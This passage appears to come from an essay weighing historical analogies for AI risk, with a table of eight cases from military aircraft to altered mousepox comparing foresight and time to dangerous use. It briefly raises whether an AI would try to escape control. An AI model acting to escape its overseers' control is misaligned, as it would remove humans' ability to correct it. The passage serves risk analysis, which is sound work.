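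Some critics want arguments about AI risk to rely on detailed models and much less on analogies. Defenders of analogies reply that nobody has a detailed model of a system that does not exist yet. Even people who forecast by simply extending current trends assume that future AI will resemble today's language models, which is itself a comparison. A close comparison can mislead people more than a remote one, because hardly anyone expects to learn the details of AI from thinking about aliens, but people easily assume that whatever holds for a language model will hold for its successors.

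A difference between two fields weakens a comparison only if it affects the point being compared. David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that biology has mandatory disease reporting, established safety standards and international law, while AI had no international laws against developing dangerous systems. This is a strong objection to expecting biology's institutions to work for AI. But it does not affect whether researchers can overlook harmful uses of their own results, which the mousepox case illustrates regardless of the laws in force.

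The most useful comparisons identify a mechanism that people can look for in AI. The nerve agent case suggests checking whether anyone is searching for the abilities that developers try to suppress, and whether developers lose money by suppressing them. The recombinant DNA case suggests checking whether safety rules cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Investigators can answer these questions with evidence about AI, and once they have, the history adds little.

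None of the historical cases involves a technology that made its own plans. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, has compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out, but a virus does not anticipate what its opponents will do. The cases therefore provide evidence about how well people foresee and control dangerous inventions, but almost none about whether an AI would try to escape control.

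The table's entries depend on judgement, especially about what counts as a new line and as a first sign. Even if four of the eight cases clearly belonged to new lines and the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%. The time intervals in the table are all longer than Byrnes's maximum of two years, but every one of these technologies needed factories, test flights or laboratory work, which software may not need.

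| Case | Same line or new line | Whether experts foresaw the danger | From first sign to dangerous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | New compared with balloons, but continuous with gliders | Yes, soon after the first flights | 8 years from the Wrights' flight to the first bombing, in 1911 |
| V-2 rocket | New compared with powder rockets | A few did, while others doubted it as late as 1943 | 18 years from Goddard's first liquid-fuelled flight |
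| Atomic bomb | New compared with proton beams and chemical explosives | Szilard did in outline, and many did after 1938 | 12 years from Szilard's idea, or under 7 from fission |
| Hydrogen bomb | New reaction, but with an atomic bomb inside | Yes, by 1942 | 10 years to the first test; never used in war |
| German nerve agents | By-product of pesticide research | No | About 6 years to mass production and 47 to use in war |
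| VX and related agents | Pesticide research again, and related to the German agents | Officials were looking, but did not know where to look | About 5 years to the choice of VX for production, and 40 to its use by Aum Shinrikyo |
| Genetically altered germs | Same methods as medical research | They foresaw accidents but left weapons off the agenda | Roughly 10 years to Soviet weapons work; no known use |
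| Altered mousepox | Same line, with an unwanted result | They mentioned it but thought it unlikely | No known misuse |
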